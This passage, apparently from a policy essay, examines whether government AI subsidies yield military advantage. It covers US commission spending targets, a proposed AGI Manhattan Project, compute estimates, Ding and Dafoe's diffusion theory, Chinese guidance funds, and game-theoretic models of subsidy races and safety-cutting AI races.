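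The comparison is only partly convincing. China could stop releasing new models, but it could not take back the copies that American companies already have. Hidden flaws in those copies, which the committees also raise, are a more serious danger. The committees also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, Chinese subsidies explain less of that progress, and American subsidies that produced better models would also give Chinese laboratories better models to copy.

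### How Beijing makes the case

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, took a similar view in its 2017 *New Generation AI Development Plan*. The plan described AI as a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It included military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military development. It also called for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment.

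Chinese planners also worry about depending on a rival, the United States, for technology. Hiratuka and Digues, writing in the *Brazilian Journal of Political Economy*, describe a strategy of building up research at home so that China needs less from abroad. Chinese policy does not rely on state money alone, however. Hiratuka and Digues stress that private companies such as Alibaba have a large part in the strategy. Under the 2017 plan, officials were to let the market lead and leave companies the main say over which technical routes to follow.

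### The $32 billion target

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked Congress to double federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in the 2026 financial year. Spending was just under $1 billion in 2020. Schmidt and Work called the commission's full $40 billion request for AI research "a modest down payment on future breakthroughs" and expected hundreds of billions to follow.

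Under the commission's schedule, government AI spending should have reached $16 billion in 2025, but CSIS puts it at roughly $3.3 billion. Reaching $32 billion on time would have taken an almost tenfold increase in one year, to more than three times the budget of the National Science Foundation. The totals are approximate because, as SCSP complains, agencies do not report their AI spending in a standard way, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

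The effect of the shortfall is hard to judge. The commission chose $32 billion to bring federal AI spending close to federal spending on biomedical research, not because it had estimated the cost of a particular military capability. The United States also kept the leading AI laboratories while spending about a fifth of what the commission wanted. The commission's members could answer that the damage will come later, when companies run out of publicly funded ideas to build on. That may be true, but a prediction about the 2030s or beyond is hard to reconcile with the urgency of their report.

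The $32 billion target is also only indirectly tied to the military aim, because the money was for civilian agencies such as the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. The armed forces would have to adopt the results, as they do with commercial inventions, and the commission had warned against assuming that this happens automatically. It proposed a National Technology Foundation to turn research into working technology, and it wanted federal agencies to become early customers. Those proposals address the problem more directly than the spending target does.

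### A Manhattan Project for AI

Three years later, another commission's report made a much more ambitious proposal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended, first on its list, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental task. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. All 12 members voted for the report.

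The commission wanted Congress to authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before lower-rated and commercial ones, so if chips or transformers were scarce, the project would get them first.

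Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, reported that the commission offered no specific investment strategy. Jacob Helberg, a commission member, told them that countries that exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the global balance of power. This is the main military argument for an AGI project. Building AGI a year early could be worth almost any subsidy if the first country to do so gains a large and lasting advantage, but it would be worth very little if a rival catches up within months.

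The comparison with the Manhattan Project also overlooks a difference in who builds the technology and who receives it. Nobody would have built an atomic bomb in 1945 without a government, and the US Army ran the project and received the weapon. Private companies are already spending heavily to build AGI, and they intend to sell it to everyone. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Others object that a national project would invite sabotage. The Genesis Mission is presented as a successor to the Manhattan Project, but it is not an AGI project.

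The commission's emphasis has changed since 2024. A year later it called for a large quantum technology programme, as Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) describes. In August 2026 its vice chair, Mike Kuiken, said its most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. The commission believes American companies have nearly used up the open internet as training material, while China is collecting data from factories and machines that could help it build military robots. On this view, access to data may be as useful a form of support as money.

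### How large a model a national project could train

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what such a project could achieve. They published it with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They assumed the US government would pool the country's private AI chips and spend as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at its peak. In 2025 that was about $122 billion a year on the Manhattan scale, or $244 billion on the Apollo scale.

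Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, known as FLOP. Berg and Ho started with the Apollo-scale budget for three years and assumed that 80% of it would buy hardware. At 2025 prices, each dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chip bought 22 billion operations per second, and they expected that figure to improve by 30% a year. The total speed of the chips would then be:

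0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 22 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations per second

The estimate assumes a 100-day run, or 8.64 million seconds, with the chips running at 40% of their top speed. Using less precise arithmetic would double the speed. Multiplying these figures gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

They then checked the answer another way. Extending the trend in Nvidia's sales, they estimated that the United States would have chips equal to 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. If the government pooled them all for 100 days, a training run could use around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹, lies between the two results. It is about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 500 times that used for the largest model at the time they wrote.

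They think electricity would not stop the project, which they estimate would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to direct it to the project. However, the 7.4 gigawatt estimate depends on chips becoming 40% more energy-efficient every year. At the power rating of the H100 servers in use in 2025, 27 million chips would need about 34 gigawatts.

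Berg and Ho concluded that a national project could bring a training run of this size forward by around two years, though they said they were neither recommending nor predicting such a project. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and heavy government buying could push up their price. Laboratories also need time for smaller test runs before they risk a huge one, and money can do little to shorten that time.

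Much of the estimated gain comes from pooling private companies' chips, although the estimate is often taken as a sign of what public money could do. The calculation based on Nvidia's sales counts only chips that companies were expected to buy anyway and puts them under one organisation. Berg and Ho thought that this pooling alone would multiply the computing available to the largest project by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year, half of the two-year gain. The government could get that half by ordering or persuading companies to share, without subsidising any new research.

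Private spending has also grown quickly. According to CSIS, private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, close to the Manhattan-scale budget. Epoch AI counted only one model above 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025 and projected about 30 by the start of 2027. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic could have 10 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2027. That would be more than Berg and Ho's project needed, though the company would use much of it to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* found that the data center campuses that companies were discussing for 2030 could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, even without a national project.

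Pooling could still make a large difference. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, so a government could in principle gather far more than any one laboratory has. The government's main contribution would now be its legal power to pool chips and give one customer priority. Berg and Ho's work also ends with the training run. A model trained on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might be extraordinarily capable, but the armed forces would still have to put it to use.

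### A study with two countries

De Oliveira, Onuki and Lyra reached the much bolder conclusion in *Pathways to Technological Hegemony* (2026) that government investment and military integration are the "most decisive factors" for leading in AI, as Inkstick's *Why the US and China are Leading the AI Race* reports. In their analysis, neither a thriving private sector nor freedom from foreign chips was essential.

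De Oliveira and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for comparing a small number of cases. A researcher marks each country yes or no on several conditions and on the outcome. A condition looks necessary if every country with the outcome has it, and sufficient if every country with the condition also has the outcome. The study assessed the United States and China on five conditions and treated both as leaders.

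The table shows why this cannot work. It includes three of their conditions and adds two they did not study: a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and a crewed space programme.

| Condition | United States | China | Looks necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High government investment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military integration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dependence on foreign chips | Yes | No | No |
| Permanent UN Security Council seat (added) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
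| Crewed space programme (added) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Outcome: leader in AI* | *Yes* | *Yes* | |

Any trait the two countries share passes the test for necessity, including a seat on the Security Council. The test for sufficiency is even less useful, because the comparison includes no country that failed to reach the lead, so no condition can fail it. The United States depends on foreign chips and China scores as less dependent, but both lead, so dependence and independence both appear sufficient.

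A better study would include countries that spent heavily and worked closely with their armed forces but still fell behind. Russia might be one. The yes-or-no scores would still be a problem. De Oliveira and colleagues give the United States a yes for government investment, while the Washington commissions complain that it invests far too little. Both can be right if they count different spending or use different thresholds, but then the result depends on which threshold the researcher chooses.

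The gap between the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers, shrank from about 9% in early 2024 to under 2% a year later. The paper credits this partly to Chinese state coordination. That is possible, but copying American models could also have narrowed the gap, and users' preferences between chatbots are weak evidence of military strength.

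### What has to be true at each link

The first link in the argument, that subsidies fund work that would not otherwise happen, is most plausible for basic research and for chip factories in safer places. It is least plausible for the largest training runs, which companies are already competing to finance. A national project could still speed up frontier AI research by pooling computing power, but the benefit would come more from government authority than from the subsidy.

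The argument that subsidies can usefully direct research depends on officials recognising what the armed forces will want and companies will neglect. The 2021 commission would probably have moved some money away from machine learning. That would have supported a wider range of approaches, but it might also have slowed progress in machine learning, the approach that worked.

Advocates of subsidies themselves worry that the armed forces will adopt AI too slowly. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report Executive Summary* warned that the armed forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster. Schmidt and Work considered the shortage of skilled people in government the greatest obstacle to buying, building and fielding AI. Subsidizing a laboratory does not put those people in the armed forces, so the case for subsidies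 depends on a separate reform succeeding.

Advocates generally assume that China will push ahead whatever the United States does. If they are right, American restraint would gain nothing, and a subsidy would provoke little additional response from China. Their case still requires the American lead to last long enough for the armed forces to use it, which it won't if Chinese laboratories can copy the results quickly. Helberg's argument about moving first depends more on how long the lead lasts than on the size of the budget.

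## The case that private capital and adoption matter more

Many sceptics agree that AI will matter in war but doubt that subsidies will decide who benefits. They make two independent arguments. Some argue that companies and investors now spend so much on AI that public research money hardly changes the total. Others focus on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors to its users. They argue that armed forces gain little from a better model until they have the skills, networks and organisation to use it, which may take decades.

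### Public and private totals

According to CSIS figures, private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times the roughly $3.3 billion in federal funding for non-defence AI research in the 2025 financial year. The gap has since widened.

US federal agencies budgeted an estimated $4.19 billion for AI research in 2025, or $3.34 billion without the Pentagon, according to NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the annual report of the programme that coordinates federal computing research. For 2026 the White House requested $2.82 billion, or $2.19 billion without the Pentagon. The final 2026 total will differ because Congress has since passed its own budgets for the main research agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. For 2027 the White House wants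 to cut non-defence research as a whole by 10%, according to *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026).

Very little of the $3.34 billion pays for frontier AI. Less than half of it funds work mainly about AI, and the rest funds the AI component of work in fields such as robotics, cybersecurity and data analysis. The largest share, $1.26 billion, goes to the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research. The "non-defence" total also includes about $86 million for the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

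Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is 14 times the $20.4 billion that the federal government spent on AI grants and contracts in the twelve years to 2024. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on data centres and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 alone and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the year. At that rate, they spend about as much each day as the $2.19 billion request.

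| Measure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Federal non-defence AI research, 2025 | $3.34 billion | Estimated agency budgets |
| Federal non-defence AI research, 2026 | $2.19 billion | White House request |
| Private investment in US AI, 2024 | Over $109 billion | Investors' money for AI companies |
| Private investment in US AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | Investors' money for AI companies |
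| Capital spending by four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts for buildings and equipment |

Investment is not the same as research spending, because an AI company may use investors' money for advertising or serving existing customers as well as for hiring researchers. Capital spending includes data centres abroad and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Adding the private totals together would count some money twice, since a laboratory can raise $1 billion and pay it to a cloud company, which then buys chips with it.

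A fairer comparison would count only what companies spend on AI research, but they rarely publish that figure. They almost certainly still spend more than the federal government. If only 2% of private investment in 2025 paid for research, that would be $5.7 billion, more than all federal agencies, including the Pentagon, budgeted for it.

The federal research figure also leaves out tax relief and purchases. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined federal contracts that mention AI and took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion to them and could eventually spend up to $91.8 billion, and the Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of that ceiling. The Pentagon may therefore influence AI companies more as a customer than as a funder of research, although many of these contracts probably pay for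 little new research.

Spending is also a poor guide to capability. The Next Web (2026) reported that American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, yet the best American models led by less than three percentage points. The Chinese figure, $12.4 billion, probably leaves out much state and corporate spending, and Chinese laboratories have also learned from American models. Still, if so large an advantage in private investment accompanies so small a lead, a few billion dollars of public money is unlikely to produce a large one. The comparison also weakens the sceptics' claim that private capital decides who leads.

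The totals show that federal research grants are too small to determine how many large training runs American companies attempt, but not whether a particular grant pays for something useful that no company would have funded.

### Ding and Dafoe's theory of slow military change

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) sets out the diffusion argument in detail. It begins with what economists call general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These keep improving, have uses in most industries, and bring their largest benefits only after people change other things to suit them.

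Factories are their clearest example. An owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the work around it. Industrial dynamos, which generate electricity, appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s.

Ding and Dafoe expect a similar pattern in armed forces, where many modest improvements, in everything from communications to supply, would matter more than any single weapon. They also expect the technology to make civilian industry more productive, so that a country can build more weapons. Both effects should take decades, because armed forces have to train people and reorganise units. They conclude that the advantage goes to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology.

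Others expect nearly the opposite. The political scientist Daniel Drezner has argued that general-purpose technologies spread quickly from leaders to laggards, and Michael Horowitz has suggested that commercial AI could narrow the military gap between countries. Ding and Dafoe answer that an army can buy the equipment for a technology such as electricity long before it can use that technology well.

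### How electricity reached armies and navies

Militaries used electricity for searchlights, telegraphs, radio and systems for aiming and firing guns, not for the death rays that many people in the late nineteenth century expected. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor who championed electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". The US Navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers feared losing their independence at sea.

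Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and by the end its factories were building 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity with much of this growth in wartime production, though governments were also spending enormous sums on the war.

They compare Britain with Russia to test whether civilian industry made the difference. The Russian military did much of what advocates of subsidies now recommend. It sponsored research, trained scientists, promoted a domestic electrical industry and became the country's largest buyer of electricity. It had some successes, including advanced electric mines and the first use of radio jamming in combat, in 1904. But Russia had few skilled electrical workers and no leading electrical companies, and it imported critical parts. When the First World War cut off those imports, Russian industry could not replace them.

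The result was disastrous at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914. One of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the equipment and skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. Germany captured about 100,000 men.

Russia might have failed because it was poorer than Britain, not because of anything specific to electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore look at submarines, a narrower technology that navies adopted in the same period. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, and its best ones matched foreign models. This suggests that the Russian armed forces could adopt a new technology that did not depend on skills throughout the economy.

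The comparison is suggestive, but the two technologies overlap. Russia's submarines were diesel-electric and relied on German engines, so they depended partly on the industry that Russia lacked. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one case cannot establish a general rule. The case also doesn't show that Russia's military support for electrification was useless, because nobody knows how the country would have done without it.

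### What the theory predicts for AI

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s. If AI follows the same timetable as electricity, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. They expect those effects to come more from logistics, communications and intelligence than from autonomous weapons. A large supply of ordinary AI engineers should help armed forces more than a few star researchers or the best model.

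The theory is therefore a stronger argument against some subsidies than others. A grant that helps a leading laboratory train a slightly better model would do little for the armed forces, while public money for engineering courses or military data networks could do much more. The Pentagon has begun to ask for such money, with $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure in its 2027 budget request, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. The programme had no funding in earlier years, and the request exceeds all federal spending on non-defence AI research in 2025.

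The prediction of a delay until the 2050s looks weaker than it did in 2021. Ding and Dafoe's dates show how much the delay varied between uses. The table applies their radio timeline to AI, treating 2012 as the equivalent of 1888, when Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves. The analogy is only rough.

| Stage in military radio | Years after 1888 | Equivalent date for AI |
|---|---|---|
| British fleet equipped with radio (1900) | 12 | 2024 |
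| First use in war (1904) | 16 | 2028 |
| Patchy global network for the British navy (1914) | 26 | 2038 |
| Complete radio equipment in the German air force (1938) | 50 | 2062 |

AI reached the second stage early. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes its use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. In February 2026 the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which uses Anthropic's Claude, helped American planners select over 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours. Anthropic had released the first version of Claude only three years before. The number of targets measures how quickly the planners worked, not whether they chose well or whether AI changed the outcome of the war.

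Maven also supports part of the theory. The Pentagon started the project in 2017, so it had spent years connecting data and training users before it added Claude. Replacing one model with another can be quick once that work is done. Elsewhere in the government, AI has spread more slowly. Denford and colleagues found AI contracts at only 28 of 441 federal agencies and judged that the government was still experimenting.

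AI may spread faster than electricity did, because a software update can reach thousands of users without anyone rebuilding a factory, and AI agents can do some of the work of adoption, such as writing code to connect old databases. But rapid progress can cause delays, because armed forces may still be testing one model when a better one appears. The forecast of the 2050s therefore already looks too late for target selection and intelligence analysis, though it may be right for armed forces as a whole.

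Even if adoption takes only a few years, it may take longer than a laboratory's lead lasts. Späth notes that open models have repeatedly come close to the frontier within months. If an army needs three years to put a new model to use and a rival can download a similar one after six months, the army that reorganises faster will probably gain more than the army whose country built the model first. Ukraine has no frontier laboratory, but more than 200 companies there help produce AI-powered drones.

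### The argument that subsidies waste money

Sceptics also argue that governments choose badly when they fund technology. Officials may pick weak firms, local governments may copy one another, and strong firms may take public money for work they had already planned.

China's government guidance funds offer some of the best evidence. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, Wei, Ang and Jia counted 1,849 of them by 2021, with a combined target of 10.18 trillion yuan (about $1.52 trillion). Only 26% had raised their full target, and about two-thirds had made no investments.

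The local investment requirements tend to put off the best investors, as does the expectation that private investors will contribute two or three times as much as the state. Leading venture capital firms can raise money without accepting such conditions. The managers who accept them are often weaker ones who need the state's money and struggle to attract other investors.

Provinces also pursue the same industries. An investment executive told Wei and colleagues that almost every province had set up a fund for medicine and biotechnology, although only a few cities had promising companies in those fields. Local leaders, who usually move on after a few years, gain more from announcing a large new fund than from managing a predecessor's.

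Guizhou, one of China's poorest provinces, shows how this can happen. In 2016 its capital, Guiyang, helped set up a big-data fund, which the founders hoped would attract 100–150 billion yuan. The province's leader, Chen Min'er, strongly backed the industry but left for another post in 2017. As of 2021, Wei and colleagues could find no investments by the fund. Companies such as Apple and Tencent stored data in Guizhou, but few local businesses needed big-data services, so the fund had few start-ups to support.

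These findings are stronger evidence of unrealistic targets than of waste. Over 61% of the funds were still raising money in 2021, and any that had not yet invested could not have lost money on bad companies. The figures also cover every industry and predate the boom in chatbots. Some funds did well. The national chip fund raised 138.7 billion yuan, more than its target of 120 billion, and earned a 125% return on its investments in five years. The main lesson for foreign governments may be that China's funds spend far less than the announced totals.

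In the United States, the objection that subsidies pay for work already planned applies most clearly to tax relief, because a company can deduct the cost of research it would have done anyway. Lack of money is also not always what holds companies back. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft lowered its capital spending forecast by $5 billion in October 2026 because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity. A tax cut would not have made that capacity arrive sooner. A young laboratory that is short of cash might respond differently to a tax cut.

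The Sling's *Should The Government Subsidize Artificial Intelligence?* argues that the public should stop subsidising American technology giants because the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for under $6 million. That figure is misleading because it covers one training run and leaves out chips, staff and earlier experiments. One outside estimate put the full cost as high as $1.3 billion. The Sling also criticises Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. But OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX are behind that venture, as Stanford HAI notes, so most of the money is not a subsidy. If frontier AI were as cheap as The Sling suggests, private capital would matter less too.

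American research grants have some protection against poor choices by officials, since expert reviewers usually assess the proposals. Kovac reported that the administration has proposed giving political appointees the final say instead. Kratsios argued that too few proposals aim for groundbreaking work. Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, objected to the change.

### What small sums can do

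Defenders of public research reply that even a small grant can be valuable if it pays for something that companies neglect, which comparing spending totals doesn't show. NITRD says federal AI research "intentionally complements industry investments".

The history of AI gives them some support. According to CSIS, federal agencies helped pay for the first AI program in the 1950s, the first chatbot in the 1960s and early systems for medical diagnosis in the 1970s. Companies later spent far more to turn such research into products. The US Army also played an important part in developing the transistor, the basic component of a computer chip.

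But this history doesn't show what another grant would achieve today. When few companies cared about AI, a government could easily find work to fund that nobody else would. That is harder now that companies employ thousands of AI researchers. Ding and Dafoe also point out that steam power and electricity grew from commercial work, so early military funding is not always necessary.

The defenders are more convincing about training. A company that trains an engineer loses the benefit if a rival hires them, but the country still benefits as long as the engineer works there. The armed forces compete for the same people, and Fiske complained in the 1890s that most of the navy's best electricians had left for civilian jobs. Public funding for university research can increase the supply of engineers at a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier data centre, though the armed forces still have to recruit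 and keep some of them.

Companies also cannot do classified testing alone. A laboratory needs the government's permission, secret data and staff with security clearance to find out whether its model gives sound advice about a nuclear weapon or reveals how to build one. Such tests can cost far less than training the model, and they may determine whether the armed forces can use it.

The White House's 2026 request would have cut funding for AI research at the National Science Foundation, which supports many university researchers and their students, by 42%, to $517 million. It would have cut AI research funding at the nuclear weapons agency by only 4%, to $82 million.

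## The case that subsidies drive a race

Other critics worry that AI subsidies will work well enough to alarm foreign governments. If one government pays its laboratories to get ahead, a rival may pay its own to catch up. Both could end up poorer and less careful about safety, with neither stronger relative to the other. This argument concerns how other states respond, which is the last of the four links between a subsidy and military advantage. It rests mostly on economic models and strategic reasoning, which can show how a race might start but not how often governments behave this way.

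### Who benefits from talk of a race

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that AI companies profit from the belief that the United States is in an arms race with China. Since the mid-2010s, industry representatives have used the idea to resist regulation. Opponents cited the race when they fought a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. More recently, the same argument has helped the largest companies win direct investment and subsidies.

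According to AI Now, officials who see a company's progress as a matter of national security have reason to fund it and to avoid regulating it. The Biden administration attached some conditions to its support for the industry, and the Trump administration dropped them when it repealed Biden's executive order on AI. OpenAI has also argued that national security requires the government to let developers train models on copyrighted work. Nvidia promotes "sovereign AI" to governments around the world, and each government that agrees becomes a possible customer for Nvidia's chips, whether or not the country's AI programme succeeds.

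This is good evidence that companies use the idea of a race, but it doesn't show that they created the rivalry or that governments would have spent less without their lobbying. American export controls also closed a large market to Nvidia and Oracle over their objections, which a government that cared only about pleasing the industry would not have done.

Bego (2026), in a paper on defence and dual-use investment for the British think tank Chatham House, focuses more on how the spending looks from abroad. American and European defence start-ups raised an estimated $7.7 billion in venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Established AI companies have also sought military contracts and presented themselves as serving their government's goals. Bego expects foreign governments to trust such companies less and to pay for alternatives at home. Over time,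 the world could split into rival blocs with incompatible AI systems. If investors lose faith in AI, governments may also feel obliged to sustain the spending for strategic reasons.

Bego calls these conclusions "inevitably speculative", and not all of them are negative. Military spending could help smaller countries build competitive AI industries, much as Cold War contracts helped Silicon Valley.

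Both arguments rest on what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, others feel less safe and respond in kind, and all of them may end up in more danger even though none wanted a war. Dual-use technology makes the dilemma worse. Chinese officials who read that the Pentagon has signed a contract with OpenAI can't easily tell whether the model will schedule repairs or plan attacks, so cautious officials will prepare for attacks. American officials have the same difficulty with Chinese companies subject to military-civil fusion.

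### Two governments, two exporters

*International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, a 1983 paper by Barbara Spencer and James Brander, uses a simple model to explain how subsidies can leave both sides worse off. Two firms from different countries sell the same product in a third country. The governments first set research subsidies. The firms then decide how much cost-reducing research to do, and finally how much to produce.

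A subsidised firm does more research and produces more, which lowers the price. Its rival then earns less from each sale, so it cuts back its research and production, and the subsidised firm takes some of its sales. The subsidy itself has no net cost to the country, because it moves money from taxpayers to a domestic firm. Without the subsidy, the firm could not have made its rival cut back, because the rival would not have believed a threat to spend more on research than was profitable. The subsidy makes the extra spending profitable, so the rival believes the firm will do it.

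But the other government can subsidise too. Spencer and Brander found that each government has a reason to do so, although the two countries would be jointly better off if neither did.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Firms in countries A and B each have production costs of $30 a unit. The price in dollars is 120 minus the number of units the two firms sell, in millions. Research costing $500 million would cut a firm's production costs to $15 a unit, but neither firm can raise the money, so it happens only if the government pays. When each firm picks its most profitable output given the other's, it sells

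(120 − 2 × its own unit cost + its rival's unit cost) ÷ 3

million units, and its profit in millions of dollars is the square of that number. With no subsidies each firm sells 30 million units and earns $900 million. If only A subsidises, its firm earns $1,600 million, or $1,100 million after the cost of the research, and B's earns $625 million. If both subsidise, each firm earns $1,225 million, which leaves $725 million.

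| Gain to each country, in $ million | B does not subsidise | B subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| A does not subsidise | A 900, B 900 | A 625, B 1,100 |
| A subsidises | A 1,100, B 625 | A 725, B 725 |

A gains $200 million by subsidising if B holds back, and $100 million if B subsidises too. B faces the same choice, so both subsidise and end up with $725 million each. If neither had subsidised, each would have had $900 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

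The result depends heavily on where the customers live. In the table they all live in a third country, so neither government counts the benefit to them when the subsidies cut the price from $60 to $50. If half lived in A and half in B, the lower price and the extra purchases it encourages would be worth $325 million to the customers in each country. That exceeds the $175 million each country lost in the table, so the subsidy race would leave both better off.

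Governments may also have no reason to race if knowledge from their research crosses borders. If either country's research cut costs for both firms, a government that paid for it alone would get $725 million and its rival $1,225 million. Neither would want to pay, and there would be too little research instead of too much. If the two governments shared one project and split the cost, each would get $975 million, the best result they can reach together in this example. The outcome also depends on how firms compete, because if a firm responds to a stronger rival by slashing its prices instead of retreating, even a country that subsidises alone can lose.

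AI has all of these features to some extent. Consumers gain from better models, and rivals learn from published research. But a government seeking military advantage cares mainly about its strength relative to its rival, which both sides cannot improve at once. A subsidy race could therefore make both countries richer through better medicine and software while leaving neither ahead militarily. The argument that subsidies drive a wasteful race is strongest for spending that has little civilian value and that the other side can match.

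### When getting ahead means taking risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the possibility of catastrophe, which the trade model lacks. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

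A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that team. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader can afford some precautions because it is ahead, but if it applies too many, the second team can win by being more reckless. The leader therefore chooses the highest level of safety at which the second team would still rather concede. That level is the leader's advantage in capability divided by enmity, so

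chance of disaster = 1 − (advantage ÷ enmity)

as long as the advantage is smaller than the enmity. If it is larger, the leader can be completely safe.

When the leader's advantage is 0.3 and enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.375 and the chance of disaster is 62.5%. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just under 0.075, for a payoff of about 0.075. If it concedes, its payoff is also 0.075, because the leader succeeds with probability 0.375 and the second team values that success at 0.2. The second team therefore gains nothing by cutting safety to win.

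The model has no term for subsidies, but the same equation shows what happens if a subsidy raises a team's capability. The starting numbers are again invented.

| What the subsidy does | Advantage | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 0.30 | 0.8 | 62.5% |
| Adds 0.2 to the leader | 0.50 | 0.8 | 37.5% |
| Adds 0.2 to the follower | 0.10 | 0.8 | 87.5% |
| Adds 0.2 to both | 0.30 | 0.8 | 62.5% |
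| Adds 0.7 to the follower, which overtakes | 0.40 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Adds 0.05 to the leader and raises enmity | 0.35 | 1.0 | 65% |

Subsidies to a clear leader make the world safer in this model, because a team with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to take precautions. Subsidies that help a follower catch up are dangerous unless they are large enough to put it well ahead of the old leader. Equal subsidies to both have no effect. The last row gives some support to AI Now's worry about race language, since a small subsidy does more harm than good if the government presents it to the public as a way to beat an enemy.

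New competitors usually make matters worse. When the teams' capabilities are random, evenly spread between zero and some maximum, and public, the average chance of disaster is

1 − maximum capability ÷ (enmity × (number of teams + 1))

provided that the maximum is smaller than the enmity. With a maximum of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.8, two teams produce a 75% chance of disaster and five produce 87.5%. By this reasoning, a world in which many governments pay for their own national laboratories is more dangerous than one with two leaders. But the added teams matter only if they have a real chance of winning, which few sovereign AI programmes do.

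Information can also be harmful, because teams take the greatest risks when they know a rival is close behind. With two teams, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 62.5% if neither knew its own capability or its rival's.

These percentages are not forecasts. Nobody has measured enmity between Washington and Beijing on this scale, and a gap in benchmark scores is not the "advantage" in the equation. The model also assumes that the race has a single, final winner. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, it assumes too that a disaster harms every team equally. A military accident that mainly hurt the country responsible would give that country a stronger reason to be careful.

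Later models differ on whether the fear of disaster can stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. A shared loss can fail to deter because a country that holds back may still suffer it if its rival goes ahead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Much depends on whether each country expects its restraint to change what the other does.

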